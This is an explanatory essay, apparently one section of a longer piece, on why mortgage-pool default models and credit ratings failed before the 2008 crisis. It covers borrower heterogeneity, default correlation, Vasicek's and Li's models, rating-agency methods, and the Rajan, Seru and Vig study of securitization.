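Even when loans default independently, adding borrowers can raise a pool's default rate. For example, a lender might have 10,000 borrowers who default 5% of the time and add another 10,000 who default 15% of the time, because most of the safer applicants already have loans. It should then expect 500 defaults from the first group and 1,500 from the second, so the pool's expected default rate rises from 5% to 10%.

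The standard deviation of the default rate is 0.21 percentage points, very slightly lower than it was for the original pool. The default rate is therefore slightly more predictable, but its expected value has doubled. Adding another 20,000 borrowers in the same proportions would narrow the spread again and leave the average at 10%. By the law of large numbers, a large pool's default rate tends to be close to its true average, but that average may differ from the lender's estimate.

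A lender that knows the newcomers are riskier can charge them more, as Greenspan said lenders were doing. But if it expects them to behave like the earlier group, it budgets for a default rate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The actual rate of 10% is then more than 30 standard deviations above its estimate. The lender was confident in that estimate because the pool was large, but a large pool doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the newcomers will behave.

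### Different borrowers with the same average

It might seem that a pool of unequal loans must be riskier than a pool of equal ones. With independent loans and a fixed average, the opposite is true, though the effect is small. If v is the variance of the default probabilities across the borrowers, the variance of the default rate is

[p(1 − p) − v]/n,

where p is now the average probability. Replace the 10,000 borrowers at 5% with 5,000 at 2% and 5,000 at 8%. The standard deviation drops from 0.218 points to 0.216.

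The reason is clearer in an extreme case where 500 of the 10,000 borrowers are certain to default and the other 9,500 are certain to repay. The default rate is then exactly 5% every year. A lender that knows the number of defaulters can predict the pool's total defaults with certainty, even if it doesn't know who they are.

Hanson, Pesaran and Schuermann (2006), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Credit Risk Diversification*, examined the case in which the borrowers are also correlated. They took 628 listed US companies at the end of 1997 and simulated a year of losses on loans to them, assuming that lenders recovered nothing after a default. They gave every company the same chance of default in one version and used a separate chance for each credit rating in another. They set the expected loss at 1.60% of the portfolio in both.

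Including the companies' ratings cut the standard deviation of losses by 20%, from 1.64% to 1.31%. The loss that the portfolio would exceed only one year in a thousand fell by almost 40%, from 12.68% to 7.79%. So an analyst who had the right average but ignored the differences between these companies would have overstated the risk.

The make-up of the portfolio helps explain the size of the effect. Companies rated CCC were only 2.3% of the portfolio, but they had a 36% chance of default and accounted for over half of the expected loss. Even in the worst year, they could not cost the lender more than 2.3% of the portfolio. Credit quality varies much less in a pool of subprime mortgages than it does from AAA to CCC, so the effect there is presumably smaller.

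Hanson and colleagues also show that ignoring differences between borrowers tends to make the estimate of expected loss too low. Suppose each borrower has a cushion against bad luck, and luck follows a bell curve. A borrower with a cushion of 1.645 standard deviations defaults 5% of the time. If half the borrowers instead have a cushion half a standard deviation thinner, and the other half have one that much thicker, the first group defaults 12.6% of the time and the second 1.6%. The pool's default rate is then 7.1%, although the average cushion has not changed. The New Century pool's average FICO score of 626 is therefore not enough to estimate how many of its borrowers will default.

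Wunderer found that ignoring differences between borrowers can also lead analysts to underestimate correlation. Analysts often estimate correlation from how much default rates have varied over time. Differences between borrowers reduce that variation, so an analyst who assumes that they all carry the same risk will mistake the steadiness for low correlation. If the analyst applies the estimate only to that same pool and keeps treating its loans as identical, the two errors roughly cancel. But if the analyst uses the estimate in a better model that allows for the differences, the result will understate the risk.

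### Which assumption does the damage?

Treating the loans as equally risky is the least harmful of the three assumptions, as long as the average is right. In the 10,000-loan pool, it changed the standard deviation by 0.002 points. The other two assumptions caused larger errors, which adding loans does not correct. Expecting new borrowers to resemble earlier ones made the average wrong by five points, and assuming that loans default independently understated the standard deviation by a factor of more than twenty.

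A higher average default rate and correlation between defaults hurt different investors. A moderate rise in the average may cost the holders of senior tranches nothing, because the junior tranches absorb it. Senior holders are at risk in years when far more borrowers default than usual, and correlation makes such years possible.

The two errors are worst in combination. Suppose again that a fall in house prices multiplies the default rate by six, and that this also applies to the riskier newcomers. They then default at 10% in a good year and 60% in a bad one, which averages 15% over time. The mixed pool has a default rate of 6.7% in good years and 40% in bad ones. A lender that expected 5% would be disappointed by the 6.7%, but might well attribute it to temporary weakness in the economy.

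### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

So far, "safer" has meant that the default rate is easier to predict. But whether a lender goes bankrupt depends on how many dollars it loses, and the total dollars at risk grow with every loan.

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) recalls offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but he said he would accept if Samuelson let him make 100 such bets. He was right that he would almost surely come out ahead over 100 tosses, since the chance of losing money overall is below 1%.

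Samuelson replied that the possible loss had also grown, from $100 to $10,000, and that a sensible person weighs the size of a loss as well as its probability. He then proved that the colleague was inconsistent. Someone who would turn down a single toss at every level of wealth the game could lead to would also want to refuse the last toss after playing 99, whatever had happened so far. For that person, 100 tosses must be worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

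The proof depends on refusing the single toss at *every* level of wealth in that range, and many people would not. Someone who has just won $3,000 may be happy to risk $100. Samuelson acknowledged in his final footnote that a long series could then be worth accepting. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and argued that accepting a series of good bets is "quite usual" for people who follow the theory of rational choice that Samuelson used. Accepting 100 bets after refusing one is therefore not always a fallacy, but it is a fallacy to think that the other 99 reduce the risk of the first.

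What the colleague should have asked for, according to Samuelson, was 100 bets at a hundredth of the size, $2 against $1. The arithmetic bears him out:

| | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| 100 bets of $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| 100 bets of $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 |

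An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the most it can lose. The risk to each of the insurer's owners falls if the number of owners also doubles, because each then has a smaller share of more ships. Samuelson called this "subdividing risks", as opposed to adding them.

His bets were independent. The case against adding more loans is much stronger when the mortgages share a risk factor. Suppose a lender has a fixed $20 million of its own money and uses borrowed funds to make loans of $100,000 each. It loses $40,000 on each default and earns $3,000 a year on every loan after its other costs. With a 5% default rate, the expected loss is $2,000 per loan, which leaves an expected profit of $1,000.

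If defaults were independent, adding loans would make this lender safer. With 10,000 loans it would expect to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of about $0.9 million, and would have practically no chance of losing money in any year.

If the lender faces the good and bad years described above, its expected profit is still $1,000 per loan. But in a bad year one loan in five defaults, and the lender loses $5,000 for every loan it holds. With 1,000 loans it loses $5 million, which it can survive. With 4,000 loans it loses $20 million, which is all of its capital. With 10,000 loans it loses $50 million, and its creditors bear $30 million of that. The chance of a bad year is 10% in each case, and every added loan is profitable on average.

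Suppose an investor can spend $10 million on either 100 of these loans or 1% of a pool of 10,000. If defaults are independent, choosing the pool reduces the standard deviation of the investor's losses from about $87,000 to under $9,000. If the loans share good and bad years, the standard deviation falls only from about $217,000 to $200,000. In a bad year, the investor should expect to lose around $500,000 either way.

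Dividing the risk still helps, because a hundred investors who lose $500,000 each may all survive a loss that would have ruined one lender. But together they still lose $50 million, and the protection lasts only as long as each of them keeps to a small share. Rajan had noticed banks doing the reverse, selling some risks and using the room this created to take on others. An investor who decides one slice is safe and buys a hundred of them holds a billion dollars in mortgages and loses $50 million in the bad year. Taking each slice from a different pool would make hardly any difference if the same fall in house prices hit them all.

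## How did rating models reduce a pool to a few numbers?

The buyer of a senior tranche wants to know how often losses will be large enough to use up all the tranches below it. A model with one kind of good year and one kind of bad year gives only a rough estimate, because real years range from excellent to terrible. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek accounted for this range with only two numbers, the loans' default probability and a correlation. He gave the result in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991), a confidential note for KMV, a credit-risk firm he had helped to found. He later published it in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002).

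### Vasicek's large pool

Vasicek was thinking of loans to companies. In his model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. Each company has a score, X, for how well its assets have done, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of default is 5%, companies with scores below −1.645 default, because 5% of the bell curve lies below that point.

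The score has two parts:

X = √r × Y + √(1 − r) × Z.

Y is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the borrower's own luck, which is independent of everyone else's. Both follow the same bell curve as X. The number r is the asset correlation, which measures how closely any two borrowers' scores move together. For loans with a 5% chance of default, an asset correlation of 0.2 gives a default correlation of about 0.06.

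Now hold Y fixed. Only luck still varies from one borrower to the next, so they default independently. In a very large pool, luck averages out, and the share of borrowers who default is simply the chance that any one of them does:

default rate, given Y = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Y) / √(1 − r)].

Here p is the default probability, Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, which converts a share back to the corresponding x.

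For the worst year in a thousand, set Y to −3.09, since the economy does worse than that with a probability of 0.1%. With p at 5% and r at 0.2, the top of the fraction is −1.645 + 0.447 × 3.09, or −0.263. Dividing by 0.894 gives −0.294, and 38% of the bell curve lies below that point. So 38% of the borrowers default, compared with 3.3% in a middling year. Other inputs give these default rates for the worst year in a thousand:

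| Default probability | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 38% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 54% |

An analyst who assumes a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.05, when the correct figures are 10% and 0.2, will prepare for a default rate of 16% in a year when the actual rate reaches 54%.

Correlation also matters in less extreme years. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) takes 100 independent mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and divides them into 100 tranches of equal size. The tenth tranche from the bottom fails if ten or more borrowers default, which happens 2.82% of the time. If the mortgages instead had an asset correlation of 0.2, that tranche would fail roughly 15% of the time.

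Losses in this model do not follow a bell curve, even though everything that goes into it does. Vasicek considers a lender whose loans have a 1% chance of default and an asset correlation of 0.4. To survive all but one year in a thousand, the lender needs capital equal to 11 times the standard deviation of its losses. If losses followed a bell curve, it would need only 3.1 times.

The model allows defaults to be correlated, so it avoids the most damaging part of the uniform-population assumption. But it still assumes that every loan has the same default probability, the same maturity and the same correlation with every other loan. To check how much this mattered, Vasicek used fourteen shared factors to simulate losses on a real bank's portfolio of 479 loans, whose default probabilities ranged from 0.02% to 6.4%. His two-number curve still fitted the large losses reasonably well, but he had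 chosen the two numbers to fit that simulation. The test shows that the curve has a suitable shape for that bank, but it doesn't show how to find the right numbers for a new pool.

### Li's copula

To price a contract on five companies, a trader needs to know when each might default and how likely they are to default together. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, starts with the time until each company defaults. He uses the market prices of a company's bonds to work out its chance of default in each future year, which he calls its credit curve. He then has to combine the five curves into one joint forecast, a problem he notes has "no unique solution" because many joint forecasts fit the same five curves.

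A copula is a rule for combining separate probability distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula does this as if each company's default depended on a bell-curve variable correlated with the others, as in Vasicek's model. A computer draws one bell-curve number for each company, using the chosen correlations, and converts each number into a percentile. It then reads a default date off the company's credit curve. For example, if a company has a 3% chance of defaulting within a year, a draw at the third percentile means that it defaults in exactly one year. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often companies default together.

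Li prices a contract that pays $1 when the first of five companies defaults, if that happens within two years. Each company has roughly a 10% chance of defaulting per year. The contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, because companies that always fail together give the buyer only one chance of being paid. The expected losses on a senior tranche, by contrast, rise with correlation.

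Press accounts after the crisis blamed Li's formula for much of the damage. But Li pointed out that CreditMetrics, a risk system J. P. Morgan had made public in 1997, already used the same copula, though not under that name. He also called the assumption of independence "obviously not realistic". He preferred market prices to rating classes partly because the classes, which agencies use "in the hope that homogeneous risks will be obtained", leave out information about individual companies. Individual mortgages had no such market prices, because nobody trades bonds issued by a single household.

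A single correlation leaves a good deal undecided. Each of the following three pools is very large, with a default probability of 5% and a default correlation of 0.053:

| Pool | How the default rate varies | Default rate in the worst year in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad years | 3.3% in nine years out of ten, 20% in the other | 20% |
| Vasicek's model, with r = 0.185 | Continuously | 36% |
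| Rare disaster | 4.6% in 199 years out of 200, 76% in the other | 76% |

A tranche that can withstand a default rate of 25% never loses money in the first pool, but in the third it suffers a catastrophic loss once every 200 years. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, derived exact limits for this problem and found them "extremely wide". It would take centuries of default records to tell these pools apart. An analyst who chooses the Gaussian copula is therefore assuming a probability of catastrophic loss that can hardly be tested against the data.

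### What the agencies did with mortgage pools

The agencies used almost none of this to rate mortgage pools. The fullest history is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), which draws on the agencies' technical documents and on 87 interviews, some with current or former agency staff.

Standard & Poor's based its mortgage ratings on an estimate of what share of a benchmark pool of prime loans would default if the conditions of the Great Depression returned. It then raised that share for weaker loans. In MacKenzie's illustration, a rate of 10% for the benchmark might become 40% for a pool of subprime loans with small down payments and little documentation. An AAA tranche would then have to survive the default of 40% of the loans. From the mid-1990s, Standard & Poor's used a loan-by-loan system to calculate this adjustment, and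 Moody's and Fitch developed similar models.

Analysts using these models first assumed a depression, then treated defaults as independent under that assumption. This is Vasicek's model with Y fixed at one very bad value, so the agencies did account for some of the correlation in mortgage pools. They also demanded more protection for pools concentrated in one region, and lenders responded by spreading their pools across regions as widely as they could.

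A 40% default rate is a severe test, slightly harsher than the worst year in a thousand under Vasicek's model for loans with a 5% default probability and an asset correlation of 0.2. The weak point was the step from 10% to 40%, because the agencies used records of earlier loans to estimate how much riskier a subprime loan was. The test was therefore reliable only to the extent that new borrowers resembled the old ones.

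Investors often had less information than the agencies, because offering documents summarized the loans in aggregate figures such as the average credit score. For example, two pools could both have an average FICO score of 640, one because every borrower scores 640 and the other because half score 700 and half score 580. Suppose the chance of default is 1% at 700 and 18% at 580, in line with the gap Freddie Mac had found between strong and weak scores, and that it rises by the same factor for each point the score falls between 700 and 580.

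A borrower with a credit score of 640 then has a 4.2% chance of default. The average default rate is 4.2% in the first pool and 9.5% in the second. In the worst year in a thousand, assuming an asset correlation of 0.2, the rates rise to 35% and 42%. A loan-by-loan model would detect the difference between the pools, but an investor who saw only the average credit score would miss it.

Buyers of the BBB tranches, who stood to lose first, often asked for the "loan tapes", the electronic records of the individual mortgages. One buyer told MacKenzie that even in 2001–2003 they might have as much as a week to study the tapes. These buyers sometimes found too many very risky loans behind the aggregate figures and refused to buy until the seller changed the pool. Buyers of AAA tranches almost never asked for the tapes.

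### What they did with CDOs

CDOs began as pools of company debt, where there was clear evidence that defaults were correlated. Of the companies that Moody's rated Ba at the start of 1974, 6.1% defaulted within ten years. For the ten years from 1981, the figure was 21.2%.

At first, the agencies dealt with this by rules of thumb. Standard & Poor's lowered the ratings of all the debts in any industry that made up more than 8% of a pool. Moody's calculated a "diversity score", which was lower for less diversified pools. It then replaced the real pool with an imaginary one that had as many bonds as the score, all identical and independent. If the score is D and the default probability is p, the chance that exactly j of the imaginary bonds default is

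[D! / (j! (D − j)!)] × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴰ⁻ʲ.

Suppose 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, have a diversity score of 20. Moody's would treat them as 20 independent bonds, each five times as large. The chance that a quarter or more of the pool defaults is then 0.26%. For 100 independent bonds it would be practically zero, so the method does account for correlation. But in a pool that follows Vasicek's model, with the same average default rate and standard deviation, the chance is about 0.7%. If Vasicek's model is closer to the truth, Moody's method gets the ordinary variation in defaults right but underestimates the chance of extreme default rates.

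Bankers who traded derivatives took over much of the CDO business in the late 1990s, and they were used to explicit mathematical models. One agency employee of the time told MacKenzie that lowering ratings by rule was "not a proper correlation method". The agencies moved to Gaussian copulas on these dates:

| Agency | Loan-level model for mortgage pools | Earlier treatment of concentrated CDO pools | Copula software for CDOs |
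|---|---|---|---|
| Standard & Poor's | Levels | Lower ratings for large industries | CDO Evaluator, November 2001 |
| Fitch | Resilogic | Apparently no explicit penalty | Vector, July 2003 |
| Moody's | Mortgage Metrics | Diversity score | CDOROM, May 2004 |

The new software still needed a correlation. Fitch estimated it from a version of the correlation between companies' share prices. Moody's relied on the judgment of experienced staff or on patterns in its own past rating changes. Standard & Poor's had too few defaults on record to estimate it well, so in 2001 it set the correlation at 0.3 for companies in the same industry and zero for companies in different ones. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, it chose 0.3 partly because that produced much the same ratings as the old rules. Standard & Poor's also continued to raise the default probabilities to allow for a bad economy.

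### AAA from the middle layers

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to show how much could depend on such choices. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and paid half its face value if it defaulted. They set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools.

In each pool, the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. The middle tranche lost money 2.07% of the time, which earned it a BBB− rating. Coval and colleagues then put the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and divided it the same way. The CDO's junior tranche lost money 57% of the time, but its middle and senior tranches almost never did. Both qualified for AAA, so 94% of a pool made entirely of BBB− securities received the highest rating.

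They then changed one input at a time without changing the tranches. The table gives the resulting ratings, without pluses and minuses:

| Tranche | Original inputs | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pools, middle | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| First pools, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| CDO, middle | AAA | BBB | None | B | C |
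| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

If the default probability is 10% instead of 5%, the CDO's middle tranche drops from AAA to unratable, and investors can expect to lose half of what they were due. The senior tranches of the original pools fall only to A. The CDO's senior tranche keeps its AAA rating in all of these cases but drops to B when the default probability reaches 12.5%.

The published results do not fit the stated correlation, however. With an asset correlation of 0.20, the middle tranche of a 100-bond pool would lose money about 9% of the time, and the CDO's middle tranche would lose money far too often for a AAA rating. The results do fit if 0.20 is the weight on the shared factor, √r in Vasicek's equation, which makes the correlation r only 0.04. If so, getting AAA from the middle layers required a very low correlation, even in a simulation.

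The zero correlation between pools probably matters more. It means that a bad year for one pool doesn't change the odds of a bad year for the other 39. That might be roughly true of 40 different industries, but it could hardly be true of 40 pools of American mortgages. Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, uses a more general model with one factor shared by all the pools and another specific to each pool. If the shared factor accounts for nearly all the variation in pool losses and the pools are large, their middle tranches fail in the same years, so the second round of pooling adds hardly any safety.

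*The Past as Prologue* (Heitfield, 2009) shows how accurate an analyst's inputs could have been at best. Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, considered loans with a true default probability of 10% in a year. The analyst was assumed to have an unlimited number of these loans to study and to know already how strongly they were correlated and how much each default would cost. Even so, with five years of data, one in ten estimates of the default probability would fall outside the range from 5.0% to 16.6%.

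The range is much wider for a tranche. If a senior tranche's true default probability were 0.91%, estimates from five years of data would fall between 0.03% and 3.5% nine times out of ten. Thirty years of data would narrow the range to between 0.34% and 1.81%. Analysts of subprime mortgages had far less than thirty years of data on lending at this scale, and they also had to estimate the correlation and the losses.

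Even a correct rating does not show how likely a security is to default in a bad year. Heitfield compared a single loan with a senior tranche backed by a very large pool, each with about a 0.9% chance of default. In the worst 2% of years, the loan has an 8% chance of default and the tranche has a 46% chance. The loan can default in any year because of its borrower's bad luck. Pooling removes that risk from the tranche, so nearly all of the tranche's defaults come in bad years. Wojtowicz concludes that accurate ratings alone would not have protected investors from heavy losses and downgrades in a recession. This is a fair criticism of rating bonds and tranches on the same scale, but it does not excuse the errors in the ratings.

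### Two departments

CDOs of mortgage securities received generous ratings even though the mortgage analysts tested their pools against a depression and the CDO analysts explicitly modeled correlation. MacKenzie attributes this to how the agencies divided the work between one group that rated mortgage securities and another that rated CDOs. When mortgage CDOs appeared, the CDO group took the other group's ratings of the securities as inputs and analyzed the rest largely as it would have analyzed a pool of company debt.

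Each group followed a reasonable routine, but the mortgage group looked at one pool at a time, and the CDO group used methods designed for corporate debt. No group had developed a way to estimate the most important risk, which was that many mortgage securities would fail together.

The mortgage group's rule about regions may have made this more likely. Suppose again that loans have a default correlation of 0.05 within a state and 0.01 between states. If one large pool is all in Florida and another is all in Ohio, the correlation between the two pools' default rates is 0.2. If each pool is half in Florida and half in Ohio, each is safer on its own, but the correlation between their default rates is 1, because the same two state economies drive both. By spreading every pool across the country, lenders left less risk for a CDO to diversify away.

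Banks profited from the gap between the two methods. They could buy BBB tranches, which paid relatively high interest, repackage most of their value as AAA tranches, which paid less, and keep much of the difference. As CDOs bought up the BBB tranches, they displaced the investors who had been asking for the loan tapes. MacKenzie thinks this very likely made reckless mortgage lending easier.

His account shows how competent people could produce bad ratings without anyone intending to. It relies partly on interviews after the crisis, when people had reasons to remember their conduct kindly. He found interviewees through other interviewees, so they are not a representative sample. He also says it is very difficult to separate the effects of habit from those of calculated self-interest.

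### Ratings above the model

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Their data came from one of the three large rating agencies and included the output of its model, so they could compare the share of each CDO that would have been rated AAA under the model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

The rating agency's model was ordinary. Griffin and Tang built a simple Gaussian copula simulation, and the share of each CDO that it rated AAA had a correlation of 0.82 with the share under the agency's model. But the correlation between the model's AAA shares and those the agency actually assigned was only 0.49. The agency had departed from its model, and 84% of the departures made the AAA tranche larger. On average, the departures added 12.1% of the CDO's value to that tranche.

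The agency added most to the AAA share of the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the lowest fifth, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model, but the agency gave 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the agency added essentially nothing, and the actual share was 85.3%.

Griffin and Tang found that possible good reasons to overrule the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain the analysts' additions. CDOs with large additions also suffered more downgrades by July 2009 than the others. If the analysts had been correcting flaws in the model, the two groups should have held up about equally well.

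Griffin and Tang also found that over 90% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average.

This is hard to explain by routine alone, because the departures so consistently favored issuers. Issuers could run the agencies' software themselves before asking for a rating, and for a small fee they could drop one agency and try another. That gave the agencies a motive to please issuers, but what the analysts were thinking cannot be inferred from the figures. The sample also includes CDOs that were not made of mortgage securities.

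MacKenzie's explanation still accounts for more of the AAA securities, because most of them came from the model. Even in the fifth with the largest additions, the model supplied over 60% of the AAA share. Griffin and Tang measured departures from the model's output, which itself depended on the ratings and correlations fed into it. Errors in those inputs would be in addition to the departures they found.

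### Disclosure of individual loans

Averages can hide weak borrowers, so an obvious remedy is to publish the details of every loan. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring this for publicly registered mortgage securities. The rules do not cover private placements, which are sales to large investors without public registration. Issuers have since used private placements to sell nearly all new mortgage securities that lack government backing, so the rules have had little direct effect on this market.

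The data were only part of the problem. The agencies already had loan-level models in the 1990s, and BBB buyers could ask for the loan tapes. An AAA buyer with the same records could have spotted a pool that mixed credit scores of 700 and 580. But each record describes one borrower, so the buyer would still have had to estimate how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell.

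## Were the new borrowers like the ones the models had learned from?

The average credit score of subprime borrowers rose during the boom, from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. An analyst who looked only at that column of the loan tapes would have concluded that borrowers were getting safer. Other columns were less encouraging. The share of loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% to about 45%, and borrowers put less of their own money into their houses. These figures come from Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. (This is Uday Rajan, not the Raghuram Rajan who spoke at Jackson Hole.)

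A rating model can weigh changes in borrowers against one another only if the records show those changes. Finding out whether new borrowers resembled earlier ones therefore requires comparing people with the same recorded numbers to see whether those who borrowed in 2006 were as likely to repay as those who borrowed in 2000.

### Vintage by vintage

In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) compared loans by vintage, the year in which they were made, using records of roughly half of the subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007. They estimated how the chance of falling behind depended on the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the documentation and other recorded features, and on changes in local house prices and unemployment after the loan was made. They then used these estimates to compare the vintages as if each had the same recorded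 features and had faced the same changes in house prices and unemployment.

With this adjustment, the figures show that loans got worse every year. The unadjusted figures hid the trend. In the counts by Golding and colleagues, for example, loans from 2003 had gone wrong less often than loans from 2001. But house prices rose quickly after 2003, and the Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) points out that the boom let homeowners refinance "even the worst mortgages", so bad loans were recorded as repaid.

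Lenders seem to have noticed some of this. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that well before the crisis, lenders had begun charging a larger interest rate premium to borrowers with small down payments.

"Quality" in this study is what remains after adjusting for recorded features and the economy. The result shows that borrowers with the same recorded features became riskier, but not why. They might have had less secure jobs or lied on their applications, or the adjustment for house prices might have been imperfect.

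### What the loan officer stopped asking

Rajan and colleagues' explanation starts with soft information. A loan officer who talks to an applicant may learn that the applicant's employer is about to cut jobs, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Finding this out takes time, and an investor in another city cannot check it, so the price the investor pays for the loan can depend only on the hard information in the file.

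Suppose 1,000 people apply for a mortgage with the same credit score, down payment and paperwork. Eight hundred of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other 200, whose jobs are insecure, have a 40% chance. A loan officer interviews all of them and turns the 200 away. The remaining 800 loans default 5% of the time, and a statistical model fitted to them will predict a 5% default rate for anyone with the same credit score, down payment and paperwork.

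The model has learned how often people with these numbers default *if they have passed an interview*. If the lender drops the interviews and lends to everyone, it should expect 120 defaults among the 1,000 loans, or 12%. The model still forecasts 5%, because the files look the same as before.

Rajan and colleagues use a formal model to explain why a lender would stop interviewing applicants. If investors paid a price that was right for borrowers who had passed an interview, the lender could also lend to the other 200 and sell those loans at the same price, since nobody could tell the difference. Investors foresee this, so they pay only what a loan to an average applicant is worth. The interviews then cost money without raising the price of the loans. A lender that expects to keep enough of its loans will still interview, because it bears the losses itself, but one that expects to sell nearly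 all of them will stop.

The change affected applicants whose hard information left real doubt. When that information was very good, an interview was never worth its cost, and when it was very bad, the lender refused the loan anyway. Rajan and colleagues therefore expected a model fitted to older loans to do worst on borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little documentation.

In this theory, investors know that the interviews have stopped, so they pay less. The errors come from people who price or rate new loans with a formula fitted to old ones.

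This is an instance of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 against relying on the large economic models that governments used to compare policies. He said that a statistical relationship found under one policy may not hold under another. For example, economists using such a model might find that unemployment is low when inflation is high. But if a government creates inflation on purpose, workers and firms will come to expect it and adjust their wages and prices, which weakens the relationship.

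If borrowers with a credit score of, say, 600 defaulted 5% of the time, that was partly because lenders interviewed applicants. Default models made loans easier to sell, which gave lenders less reason to interview and so changed the relationship between scores and defaults. Even a careful statistician with perfect records of the old loans would have mispredicted defaults on the new ones.

### A model fitted before the boom

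The share of subprime loans that lenders sold into securities rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006, by Rajan and colleagues' measure. They treated 1997 to 2000 as the period of low securitization and looked at how lending changed afterwards. Their main results are for loans to people buying homes to live in.

Soft information can't be observed directly, but interest rates can show whether lenders used it. If loan officers act on what they learn in interviews, two people with the same credit score and down payment will often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among people with the same score also narrowed, by nearly 7% a year for scores from 500 to 599 and about 2.5% a year for higher scores. Standardized contracts could explain some of the narrowing,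 but it isn't obvious why they would affect borrowers with low scores so much more.

They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000. It used credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether there was a prepayment penalty, with separate estimates for full-documentation and low-documentation loans. Standard & Poor's used a similar approach. They used the model to predict what share of each later vintage would default within two years.

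The model predicted too few defaults for loans made in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew over time. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, compared with the model's prediction of about 6%. The errors were larger for borrowers with lower credit scores and higher loan-to-value ratios, as the theory implied. From 2003 onward, they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same zip codes, so local slumps are unlikely to explain the difference.

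An obvious complaint is that no analyst in 2006 would have used a model that stopped learning in 2000. Rajan and colleagues therefore refitted it each year with all the loans made up to then. In a further version, they also gave it the actual change in house prices in each state over the two years after the loan, which nobody could have known at the time. The table shows how far actual default rates exceeded the predictions, in percentage points:

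| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 only | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted every year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted every year, with future house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Up-to-date data and perfect foresight about state house prices removed about three-quarters of the original error for 2006. Rajan and colleagues emphasize the remaining error, which is roughly half of the refitted model's error over the two years.

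Part of that remainder may come from the fall in house prices rather than from missing interviews. Prices had been rising almost everywhere in the years the model learned from, so its estimate of the effect of a fall was based on differences between fast and slow rises. If a fall does more damage than those differences suggest, the model will predict too few defaults even if lenders are as careful as ever. State averages also understate the fall in the neighborhoods where prices dropped furthest.

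Loans made from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence, because the national house price index didn't fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Giving the model future house prices made little difference to its errors for those loans, and made them slightly larger for 2002 and 2003. Rajan and colleagues also tested the model on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, using only data from earlier years. The average error was close to zero for these loans, which were made when securitization was low. The model began to fail as securitization rose.

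Other things were changing over the same years, and Rajan and colleagues considered two of them. Selling loans gave lenders cheaper funding, which could make it profitable to lend to riskier people at any given score. But lenders would presumably have charged those people more, so the range of interest rates at each score should have widened, and it narrowed. Borrowers might also have found ways to inflate their scores. Inflated scores should fall soon after the loan, but in a separate set of records these drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, the opposite of the pattern that would explain the models' errors.

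The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), gives a less innocent account of lenders. It says they have an incentive to make loans that look good on the features they report to investors, even when other facts suggest a weaker borrower. A lender might therefore know about a borrower's shaky job and lend anyway. The paper also finds that interest rates became worse at predicting defaults as securitization increased, which is consistent with the loss of information that loan officers used to have about borrowers.

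There is little sign that the rating agencies allowed for the change. If they had, they would have demanded a larger cushion of junior tranches beneath the AAA tranches in pools where the old model underestimated defaults most. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the size of the cushion and the degree of underestimation among pools of loans from 2005 and 2006. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans with no documentation by about 60%, too late for investors who already owned them.

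### Models that failed without securitization

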